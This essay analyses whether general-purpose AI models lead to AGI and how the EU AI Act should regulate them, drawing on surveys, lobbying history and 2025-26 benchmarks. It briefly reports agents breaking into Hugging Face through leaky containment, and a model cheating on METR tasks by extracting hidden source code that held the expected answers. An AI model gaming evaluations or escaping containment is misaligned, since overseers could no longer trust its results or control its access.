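The usual substitute is to have the model read a record of its past work. Suppose an employee hears and reads 9,000 words an hour for 1,800 hours a year. That is about 16 million words, or 22 million tokens, so a model that can take in a million tokens could read less than a twentieth of it at once. Saved notes help, but some knowledge, such as a feel for which customers are about to leave, is hard to write down. Continuing to train the model can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which new lessons overwrite old ones.

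Defenders of the current approach answer that companies can retrain a model every few months on what its users did, so that every copy benefits at once. If a million copies each learn something in a day and the developer can combine the results, slow learning by each copy matters less. Developers also now train models by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. This weakens Sutton's complaint that models only imitate, though the learning still mostly stops before release. Neither Sutton nor Karpathy regards the problem as insoluble. Karpathy's estimate is a decade from 2025, which is not long for a legislator, given how long the AI Act took.

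### What AI researchers told AAAI

The usual evidence cited for expert doubt is AAAI's survey, in which 76 per cent of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Of the survey's 475 respondents, about 20 per cent were students, 67 per cent gave academia as their main affiliation, 19 per cent worked in corporate research, and just over half were in North America.

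The 76 per cent may not be a share of all 475 respondents, because they chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning, and only 31 per cent answered those on embodied AI. If as few people answered the AGI questions as answered those on embodied AI, the 76 per cent would be about 112 people. People with strong opinions about AGI were also presumably more likely to answer.

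The question was also only about scaling up "current AI approaches", a category broader than language models. A respondent who expected language models plus one new idea about memory to produce AGI by 2035 should have answered "unlikely". The respondents answered by early 2025, before the release of any of the models that people argue about now. The survey is good evidence that many researchers expected AGI to need something new, but not that they thought AGI was far away or that general-purpose models wouldn't help find what was missing. The estimate from a larger 2023 survey of nearly 3,000 researchers, which ITU also cites, was a 50 per cent chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047.

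### From "not the route" to "no rules"

LeCun has concluded from his technical view that it is too early to regulate leading AI models. In October 2023 he told the *Financial Times* that doing so would be like regulating the jet airline industry in 1925, before anyone had invented such aircraft. In a part of the interview reproduced by Today in the Markets, he called the debate on existential risk "very premature" until somebody had a design that could rival a cat at learning. He also argued that rules on research and development would lead to "regulatory capture", in which the leading companies shape the law to keep competitors out, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*.

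The analogy with aviation is a good one, but it supports regulation. Governments were already regulating aircraft in 1925. An international convention of 1919 required pilots to have licences and aircraft to have certificates of airworthiness, and the United States passed its own law in 1926. Governments wrote these rules for propeller planes, but when the first jet airliner, the British Comet, began to break up in flight in the 1950s, the authorities could withdraw its certificate. LeCun is right that nobody in 1925 could have written a sensible standard for jet engines. By the same reasoning, nobody should now try to write detailed safety standards for an AGI whose design is unknown, but this is no argument against rules for the models that exist.

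General-purpose models can do harm even if they are not on the route to AGI. Posner, in *It's Time to Regulate Frontier AI the Way We Regulate Drugs*, bases his case on Anthropic's Mythos, a model that can find and exploit hidden flaws in the software of banks, power grids and governments. Anthropic delayed its public release and gave access to more than 40 organisations.

LeCun thinks today's models are too weak to be a threat, but he doesn't deny that they misbehave. His own slide describes autoregressive models as "not controllable", and a commenter in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* observed that many people in AI safety agree with him about this. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that such incidents were "totally preventable" and that the isolated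 environments meant to contain the agents were "leaky and horribly designed". This is a reason not to fear a machine uprising, but safety law exists to deal with preventable harm to outsiders caused by a company's poor engineering.

The argument about capture is more persuasive, and it doesn't depend on whether language models lead to AGI. In his UN speech, LeCun compared limits on access to AI with limits on the printing press in the fifteenth century, and warned against a world that gets its information through a few companies' systems. A licence that only the largest firms could afford might bring that about, but rules that apply only to those firms, such as California's most demanding duties, would not.

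Other sceptics have reached the opposite conclusion about law. Marcus told the US Senate in May 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, as well as safety reviews before models were widely released, largely because the models are unreliable. In AAAI's survey, 60.62 per cent of those who answered the questions on ethics and safety named regulation as a key strategy for AI safety. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* highlights another result, that 77 per cent put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly. The people who answered these questions may not be the same group that produced the 76 per cent figure, so we can't tell from the survey how many people both doubted the route to AGI and wanted regulation.

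Even if these models are not the route to AGI, they need no rules only if AGI is the only good reason for having rules, and hardly anyone believes that. AGI can also justify a rule even when these models are unlikely to lead to it. On the invented figures used earlier, a rule was worth having as long as the chance was above 2 per cent, and people often call things "unlikely" when their chance is higher than that. Bouchard puts the chance below 0.1 per cent for the period up to 2032. If it were that low for the whole future as well, the rule would not be worth having.

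If LeCun is right about the technology, a model that leads to AGI might fail the test for a general-purpose model in the European Commission's guidelines. The test includes whether a model can generate language or turn text into images or video. A world model that controlled robots might do none of these, however capable it was. The Act's definition is broad enough to include such a model, but a company relying on the guidelines alone could easily conclude that the rules didn't apply.

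## Two legal arguments that do not depend on AGI

Most of the organisations that lobbied over the AI Act's treatment of general-purpose models said little about AGI. Some wanted the law to cover the models because they were already causing harm in other companies' products. Others wanted it to regulate how people use AI and leave the underlying models mostly unregulated. Neither position depends on AGI being near.

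### One model under hundreds of products

One argument for having the law cover the models is that many applications can depend on a single model. The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) notes that one language model can underlie several hundred applications, so "a single failure could affect hundreds of downstream AI applications". The institute's other papers show that it worried about AGI, but this one never mentions it. Its examples are failures that had already happened: GPT-3 had associated Muslims with violence, language models had revealed personal data from their training text, and a chatbot built on GPT-3 had advised a mock patient to commit suicide in a company's test.

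The institute based part of its reasoning on that of ALLAI, an organisation that promotes responsible AI. If the law exempts the developer, the companies that use its model have to bring it up to the high-risk standard themselves, which may be technically impossible for them. They also carry full responsibility for any damage, with no proper means of redress against the developer. The institute therefore wanted both the developer and the company that adapts the model to count as providers.

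Ten organisations, including the institute and the digital rights groups Access Now and European Digital Rights, made a similar proposal to the European Parliament that October. Their letter, *Call for better protections of people affected at the source* (2022), proposed dividing duties by control, resources and capability. Developers would handle risk management, data governance, technical documentation and general tests of accuracy. Companies using the model would handle human oversight, record-keeping and any further tests their own use required. Mozilla's brief *Artificial Intelligence Act*, from late 2022, explains that neither side can do the whole job, because a developer can't properly test for a use it doesn't know about and a downstream company can't document data it has never seen.

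*Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* (Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues, April 2023) is the best-known statement of the argument, and it opposed any exemption for developers. Amba Kak directs the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, and Timnit Gebru and Alex Hanna work at the Distributed AI Research Institute. The brief had 57 further signatories, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk*. ChatGPT had made the subject popular by then, but a co-author told Hendrix (2023), in *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk*, that the discussions behind the brief had begun before ChatGPT's release.

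Gebru and colleagues list three harms: hate speech, narrow or biased views learned from the data, and the reproduction of phone numbers and medical documents. They claim that these harms occur no matter how a downstream company adapts the model, and that people can address them only in the model itself.

The developer of a general-purpose model can usually repair a flaw more completely than downstream companies can, and can do it once instead of hundreds of times. But outsiders can also find flaws and reduce them. In 2021 Abubakar Abid and colleagues, who had no access to GPT-3's training data or parameters, had the model complete the phrase "Two Muslims walked into a", and 66 per cent of the completions were violent. When they added flattering adjectives to the prompt, the figure fell to 20 per cent, which was still higher than for other religious groups. A downstream company could therefore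 have reduced the bias by about two-thirds but not removed it.

Gebru and colleagues also criticized the Council's exemption for providers that ruled out high-risk uses in their instructions. They compared it to privacy notices, which companies publish and hardly anyone understands. A disclaimer doesn't change the training data, and it moves the liability to firms that did not choose that data.

The supply-chain argument supports different rules from the argument about AGI. Someone worried about AGI has little reason to regulate a model of GPT-3's size today, but a mediocre model used in 300 products can spread a flaw to all of them. The supply-chain argument is therefore the better case for the AI Act's lower tier, whose main duties are to document a model and inform the companies that build on it. But it also supports covering much more than that tier does. Gebru and colleagues wanted to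 include facial recognition services and statistical models for allocating welfare benefits, and they praised the Council's broad definition for that reason. The Act's final definition leaves out many such systems because each performs one narrow task. Training compute is also a poor proxy for supply-chain risk, which depends on how many products rely on the model.

They were more cautious about what developers should have to do. There was no settled method for testing a general-purpose model for every kind of harm, and they feared that a law naming particular benchmarks would turn testing into a box-ticking exercise. A facial recognition model, for example, can score well overall but much worse on minorities.

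### The charge that AGI is a distraction

Some of the same people think talk of AGI makes present harms harder to regulate. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two co-authors replied that it was dangerous to be distracted by an imagined AI utopia or apocalypse. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. That August, Hanna and Bender argued similarly in *Scientific American*, citing wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography.

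Critics object to the focus on extinction for two reasons. Lawmakers have limited time, and discussing extinction leaves them less of it to address discrimination. Companies may also welcome the subject, because warning that their product could end the world advertises how powerful it is.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested something close to the first part. They showed people headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits, and then asked what worried them. The post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* gives the sample as 10,800 people. Reading about catastrophe made people more worried about it, but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which still worried them more.

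This is good evidence about the public, but the charge is about lawmakers. A survey respondent can worry about two things without giving up either, whereas a negotiator may have to trade one article of a law for another. Hoes was careful on this point, telling the University of Zurich only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

The history of the AI Act partly supports each side. The Future of Life Institute signed the October 2022 letter alongside groups that cared mainly about present harms, so the two camps were allies on whether the Act should cover general-purpose models at all. They compete more over what the duties should contain. Discrimination isn't one of the four risks that signatories of the Code of Practice must always assess, although a company may have to consider it among other possible risks. The EU has also postponed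 its rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, but its stated reasons were unrelated to AGI.

Campaigners who worry about AGI have a practical reason to talk about nearer harms as well. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) conclude that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public pressure. They also found that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health, and checked this by testing messages on 1,063 people.

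### Regulating what people do with AI

Opponents of rules for models argue that risk depends on the context in which a model is used. For example, a job applicant may ask a model to summarise her CV so that she can improve it, and an employer may ask for the same summary to decide whether to reject her. The model does the same work both times, but only the employer's use threatens her chance of a job.

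OpenAI applied this reasoning to its own product in *OpenAI White Paper on the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act*, which it sent to EU officials in September 2022. The company wrote that GPT-3 was not high-risk "by itself", though people could put it to high-risk uses. Perrigo (2023) published the document in *TIME* the following June. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, his accompanying article, reports that Microsoft and Google had also argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that set out to use AI for a high-risk purpose.

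OpenAI made a particularly good point about the drafting of the French text, which withheld its exemption from any provider with "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". A company could keep the exemption by not investigating misuse, since an investigation would find such reasons. OpenAI proposed exempting a provider that ruled out high-risk uses, regularly assessed how people might misuse its system, and took reasonable steps against the risks it found.

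This is better than a bare disclaimer, but the provider would largely be judging its own efforts. Daniel Leufer of Access Now told Perrigo that it amounted to "trust us to self-regulate". OpenAI's account of its safeguards also weakens the case for leaving developers out. It reviewed customers who signed up, monitored what they did with GPT-3 and could stop repeated abuse, which no regulator of a single use could do across all its customers. (A developer gives up most of this control if it lets people download the model.)

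Parliament's June 2023 text did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, and OpenAI told *TIME* that it supported the separate category for foundation models. OpenAI's customer guidance, *EU AI Act*, says the company now publishes summaries of its training content under Article 53. In *Advancing responsible AI across Europe*, OpenAI promises to keep strengthening its compliance, and duties of this kind have evidently not driven it out of Europe.

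Other companies objected to covering the models at all. Open Future's *BSA publishes open letter on GPAI* (2022) reports that in September 2022 ten software industry associations called the inclusion of general-purpose AI a "fundamental departure" from the Act's original objective. In the letter, BSA and its partners pointed out that the Commission had considered and rejected a law covering all AI, including uses that pose little risk. A year later about fifteen associations asked the negotiators to let developers prohibit high-risk uses or limit their liability for what third parties did, according to Agence Europe's *Around fifteen associations call on EU not to impose overly stringent requirements*.

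The most powerful support came from France, Germany and Italy, which circulated a joint paper on 18 November 2023, three weeks before the final deal (date from Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*). In *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), they wrote that the risks lay in how people applied AI systems "rather than in the technology itself". They opposed two tiers of rules for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct".

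Even this plan would have required every developer to publish a model card, a short document describing a model's capabilities, limits, intended use, known biases and security tests. A public body could have checked the cards. Developers would have faced no penalties at first, but governments could have introduced them later if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and didn't correct the breaches.

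The Future of Life Institute replied that developers would write the model cards about their own models, with no outside check on their tests, and that a company can leave a voluntary code at any time. X, formerly Twitter, had already left the EU's code on disinformation. The final Act rejected the three governments' position on tiers and penalties, although developers got a first year without fines.

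### Small firms on both sides

The three governments hoped that lighter rules would help European companies compete. ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation* reports that Cédric O, a former French digital minister, warned that the Act could kill Mistral, a French AI company he had become involved with. Young companies cannot afford the same lawyers and testers as Google. *The European Union AI Act*, an analysis by the economic think tank Bruegel, adds that strict rules for large models could confine small European developers to models below the compute threshold, far behind the most advanced ones.

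But most small technology companies build on large models trained by others, so rules that apply only to how models are used leave the expensive work to these small companies. The Future of Life Institute cites the European Digital SME Alliance, which represents 45,000 businesses and opposed putting a disproportionate burden on application developers. Shrishak (2023) argued that deregulation would help the existing American companies dominate.

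A rule for model developers therefore costs a few small firms a great deal and may save many others a little, so appealing to "small firms" in general cannot settle the argument. If, hypothetically, the rule cost 20 European developers €1 million each and saved 10,000 downstream companies €5,000 each in testing and legal advice, the total cost would be €20 million and the total saving €50 million. If each company saved less than €2,000, the cost would exceed the saving.

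Protecting research is a better reason for caution. Mozilla supported duties for developers but feared that the 2022 drafts would deter volunteers and academics from publishing open models, which outsiders need to study safety. It proposed exempting non-commercial open models whose developers released the information that downstream companies needed. The final Act partly meets this concern with exemptions for research and open models. Bruegel sees a drawback in the relief for open models, which shifts responsibility to companies that modify or use them. Many developers also release a model's parameters without its training data, so an open model can still be hard to document.

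### AI as normal technology

The fullest recent argument for concentrating on uses is "AI as Normal Technology", an essay that the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they put it in the same class as electricity, the car and the internet, as Thompson (2026) explains in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. Such technologies change the world, but only as fast as people and organisations learn to use them.

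In his slides on the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes inventing a method, making products from it and getting people to adopt them. He sees a big gap between models and products, so a model's test scores are weak evidence of whether a product built on it is useful. Narayanan and Kapoor think the same gap limits what developers can do about safety. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish advertising shoes from stealing passwords. Email filters, banks and employers have more of that context, so efforts to stop the theft should focus on them.

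Narayanan and Kapoor generalise this into a policy of resilience, which means strengthening society's defences against misuse and accidents wherever they come from. The alternative is nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful models in few hands. According to a summary of *AI as Normal Technology*, they object that nonproliferation concentrates power and creates single points of failure. They mean that safety would depend on a few companies keeping control, whereas supporters of model rules use the same phrase for a flawed model.

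According to a review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, they oppose only what they see as overly aggressive safety laws, such as the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Their argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as misinformation, deepfakes or the displacement of workers. Newsom vetoed the California bill partly because, he said, it took no account of whether a system was deployed in high-risk settings. A year later he signed the milder SB 53.

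The comparison with other technologies doesn't show that manufacturers should escape regulation. Governments license drivers but also require crash tests for cars, and they set standards for both electricians and electrical appliances. Resilience also works better against some harms than others. A company can filter phishing emails before its staff see them, but a rejected applicant can't screen out a biased ranking and may never learn that the ranking was biased.

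Narayanan and Kapoor announced in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they were turning the essay into a book, due in 2027. They have also done more work on measurement. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper they co-wrote on evaluating AI agents. The paper suggests that developers should measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. For example, an agent could choose the best job candidate nine times out of ten and still rank the same CV differently from one day to the next. Since Narayanan and Kapoor want developers to measure this, they evidently think safety work belongs to developers as well as to the people who use AI.

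Someone can also accept their policy while rejecting their forecast. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens calls their view of AI as merely a new tool deeply wrong, yet thinks their policy conclusions may be correct. Better defences are more urgent if attackers are about to get much stronger.

### A hiring tool that ranks one group lower

In its brief, Mozilla tests the division of duties on a hypothetical company that uses a general-purpose model to summarise job applicants' writing samples, having adapted the model with samples from past applicants. The legal problem is clearer when the supply chain is slightly longer. Suppose a developer trains a model, a software firm adapts it into a tool that ranks job applicants, and an employer buys the tool. The tool ranks people from one ethnic group lower than equally qualified people from others.

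Both sides would call this use high-risk. OpenAI agreed in 2022 that a system should be considered high-risk if it makes employment decisions or is a primary input to them, and it would not have supported using GPT-3 to decide who was eligible for a job. The table shows who would be responsible under a law that regulated only uses, under one that divided the duties as Mozilla and the civil society groups wanted, and under EU law in December 2026.

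| Task | Rules for uses only | Duties shared along the supply chain | EU law in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the bias | software firm and employer | developer tests the model, software firm and employer test the tool | developer documents its methods for detecting bias in data; duties for the hiring tool start in December 2027 |
| Document the training data | software firm, for the data it added | developer and software firm, each for its own data | developer |
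| Repair the flaw | software firm, in the tool | developer in the model, software firm in the tool | no specific duty to repair the model; duty to correct the tool starts in December 2027 |
| Pay damages | employer | employer, with better redress against the developer if the Future of Life Institute had its way | employer |

**Detecting the bias.** The employer can begin with a simple ratio:

selection ratio = share of group X shortlisted ÷ share of other applicants shortlisted

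If an employer shortlists 48 of 400 applicants from group X and 120 of the 600 others, the shares are 12 and 20 per cent and the ratio is 0.6. American regulators have treated a ratio below 0.8 as a rough warning sign since 1978. With 1,000 applicants, chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in a thousand times. But an employer with 100 applicants might shortlist 5 of 40 and 12 of 60, which gives almost the same ratio and could easily be due to chance. Many European employers also don't record applicants' ethnic origin. The software firm can detect such gaps more easily because it can combine results from all its customers.

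Another method, open to anyone with access to the tool, is to submit the same CV thousands of times under different names. In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington tested three models this way on more than 500 CVs. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85 per cent of tests and names associated with women in only 11 per cent. All three were adaptations of the same base model, Mistral 7B. The results are consistent with a flaw inherited from that model, but the researchers tested no other family of models, so the flaw could equally be common to most models trained on web text.

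The software firm can then run the test on the developer's original model. If the gap disappears, the firm's own data probably caused it. The developer's tests alone couldn't have shown this, because the developer never saw that data.

The supply-chain argument is strongest for documenting the training data, since only the developer knows what it used in the initial training and, as Mozilla points out, it may regard that data as a trade secret. The model card that Italy, France and Germany wanted would have included studies of bias but not necessarily a description of the data. The AI Act requires the developer to give downstream companies information about the type and origin of its training data. The software firm may learn from this that the developer used web pages and books, but probably not why the model prefers one name to another.

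**Repairing the model.** The software firm can delete names from CVs before the model reads them, but schools, clubs and languages often reveal the same information. Reuters reported in 2018 that an experimental Amazon recruiting program marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Amazon's engineers corrected the terms they had found but couldn't be sure the program wouldn't discriminate in other ways, and the company abandoned it. The engineers had built the program and had all its data, so even full access to a model doesn't guarantee that it can be repaired.

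If 300 products inherit a bias from the same model and each company has a 90 per cent chance of finding and fixing it, about 30 products will stay biased. A successful repair by the model's developer could reach all the products except those that run a downloaded copy or keep using an older version. But the repair may also change how the model behaves in other ways, so all 300 companies would have to test their products again.

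A rejected applicant in the EU would normally sue the employer for damages. Under EU equality law, an apparently neutral method that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless the employer can justify it as an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. The applicant doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. Once she has shown facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. This supports the claim that existing law applies to the company using AI.

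Those facts are hard for her to get. A German company twice turned down Galina Meister, a software specialist of Russian origin. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that she had no right to learn whether the company had hired someone else or on what criteria, although a refusal to disclose anything could count as evidence against it. An applicant ranked by software may not even know which model the employer used.

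The employer can try to recover its losses from the software firm, and the software firm from the developer, but their contracts may limit what either has to pay. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from December 2026, cover software but do not treat discrimination by itself as damage. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability that would have helped claimants obtain evidence, but in 2025 it announced that it was withdrawing the proposal. Fines under the AI Act don't go to the applicant. In 2024 a federal court in California allowed a rejected applicant's claim against Workday, a supplier of hiring software, to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. That theory may also apply to the software firm, but it would be harder to apply to a developer that never dealt with the employer.

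## What the evidence of 2025 and 2026 shows about the route

A test result can help settle whether general-purpose models lead to AGI only if the two sides expected different results. LeCun had already conceded that language models can be a little inventive in mathematics and coding, so another record in those subjects doesn't refute him. Tests of whether models can learn unfamiliar skills, do ordinary paid work and carry out research are more informative, because sceptics expected the models to do badly on them.

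### Learning an unfamiliar game

Chollet designed his ARC puzzles to test whether a system can learn something new, and for years language models failed most of them. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5 per cent on the original puzzles and 90.4 per cent on a harder second set, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, had by then moved on to a third kind because, as its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains, developers can expand their training data to target any fixed set of puzzles, however carefully designed.

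ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple turn-based games with no instructions and no stated goal. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A new player has to try the controls to find out what they do, work out how the patrols move, guess the goal and then plan a route. People with no training solved all 135 environments.

A model's score depends on how few actions it needs compared with a person. For each level:

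level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

If a person needs 20 actions and the model needs 40, the model scores 25 per cent. If the model needs 200, it scores 1 per cent, so trying actions at random scores almost nothing. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the human figure at launch came from the second-best of ten first-time players.

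| Model | Date | Score with the standard software |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March 2026 | 0.37% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | summer 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model that autumn, also scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both harnesses. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. With the "Provider Adapter", it keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and the software condenses long conversations. News reports often compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, but The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these results come from different tests. Sol scored 38.3 per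 cent when OpenAI ran it with similar settings.

I think the higher figure is a fair measure of what the model can do. Human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so discarding a model's reasoning after each action gives it a handicap they don't have. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepts general settings that are open to all customers and weren't developed for the test. He rejects software that contains knowledge of the benchmark. With a harness built for one known game, Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on that game and zero on an unfamiliar one.

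With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", far more than it scored at maximum effort with the standard harness. Its difficulty was evidently in keeping track of what it had found out, which fits the complaint that language models have poor memories.

On 96 per cent of levels, Astra, with the adapter and maximum effort, needed fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. On average, it needed about half as many. ARC Prize admits that it had expected people to remain more efficient than AI. That failed prediction matters more than the headline score, because Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills.

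But his definition also counts prior experience, and developers may have trained their models on many similar games. Opus 5 came out after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, its improvement over its predecessor was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on that genre. But the human players presumably also had prior experience of video games.

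ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules, definite goals and a narrow format. They are also short, so a model can do well without remembering anything for months, as a new employee learning a job must.

### Mathematics and compounding errors

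The research institute Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. Tier 4 contains the hardest problems, some of which could occupy a specialist for weeks. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of it. In September 2026 Astra solved all but one of the problems, a score of 97.6 per cent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this up to 98. Astra later solved the last problem that no AI had managed before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

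The two scores are for slightly different sets of problems, because Epoch issued a corrected set in June 2026 after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. OpenAI also paid for the benchmark and has had access to many of the problems. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in graph theory. If mathematicians confirm the proof, leaked answers can't explain it, because no proof was known before.

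These results count against LeCun's argument that errors compound. Suppose a Tier 4 solution takes 20,000 tokens of working, a figure chosen for illustration. Under his formula, a model that succeeds 97.6 per cent of the time can make an error it never recovers from only about once in 800,000 tokens. The models surely make mistakes more often than that, so they must be correcting most of them.

LeCun can answer that mathematics is one of his two exceptions. That is a reasonable defence of his wider view, but not of his claim on the slide that autoregressive models are "doomed", because the formula on the slide applied to mathematics too.

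### Longer tasks, and how often they succeed

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete. It records how long skilled people take to do software and research tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's "50 per cent time horizon". A horizon of three hours means that the model completes about half the tasks that would take a skilled person three hours, not that the model works for three hours.

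*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives rounded time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 of December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. But METR's 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66, because the model could do nearly all the tasks, leaving too few hard ones to find its limit. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks.

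Longer tasks have since extended the range. METR published its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies partly on a report by The Information, says that models such as Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. If the horizon kept growing at that rate, about tenfold a year, it would be about ten working weeks in November 2027 and two working years in November 2028.

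Cheating makes the measurements less certain. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its time horizon therefore depended heavily on whether METR counted such attempts as failures. Cheating in this way shows that a model is capable, but an employer couldn't use it in place of one that does the work.

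A success rate of 50 per cent is also too low for most jobs. METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results, and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, the curve was close to:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + t/h)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task and h is the model's 50 per cent horizon. The chance of success is 80 per cent when the task is a quarter as long as the horizon, and 99 per cent when it is one ninety-ninth as long. METR's published values for that model were 59 minutes at 50 per cent and 15 minutes at 80 per cent. If a model with a 40-hour horizon followed the same curve, the results would be:

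| Chance of success | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours |
| 80% | 10 hours |
| 90% | 4.4 hours |
| 99% | 24 minutes |

The curve is least trustworthy at 99 per cent, and its shape differs between models. In November 2025, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at nearly five hours for a 50 per cent success rate but only 27 minutes for 80 per cent. But the horizons at the two rates have grown at similar speeds over the longer run, as Witkin's *Against the METR graph* acknowledges. Lower reliability therefore delays when models can do a given task dependably, but it is not by itself evidence that they never will.

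Witkin's objection to the tasks is harder to answer. A computer scores the tasks, none involves other people or agents, and few penalize mistakes, whereas a programmer who deletes a customer's records can't simply try again. The time horizon is good evidence of rapid progress on well-specified technical work, but much weaker evidence about other work.

### Ten abilities and an uneven profile

The totals that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-5 conceal a very uneven profile.

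| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory, storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory, retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

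Reasoning, mathematics and auditory processing account for 19 of the 30 points GPT-5 gained. Neither form of long-term memory improved. This favours the view of Sutton and Karpathy, who said the main thing missing was learning on the job, over the view that general improvement would fix every weakness at a similar rate.

A simple total lets strength in one ability make up for the lack of another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system is generally intelligent if it can't retain anything new between sessions, whatever its other scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also disputes the use of the ordinary average. One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. GPT-5 would then score zero overall because it scored zero for storage, but a single point for storage would raise its overall score to 49 per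 cent. A regulator who used either number would be relying on somebody's opinion about whether memory is indispensable.

In November 2026, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still based part of its analysis on the 2025 scores. Given the ARC results, those scores are certainly out of date for reasoning, but it is less clear whether they are out of date for storage. Agents now keep notes and condense old conversations, but Reynolds regards large context windows and outside retrieval as ways of faking a persistent memory.

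### Work that a client would accept

The Remote Labor Index tests models on projects that freelancers have already done for money. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI introduced it in October 2025 (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). Its 240 projects include architecture, animation, audio and data analysis (Scale Labs, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*). The freelancers' median time was 11.5 hours per project, and the median price was $200. The index excludes physical work and work that requires talking to the client. Each model's result is compared with the freelancer's by people, and passes only if a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

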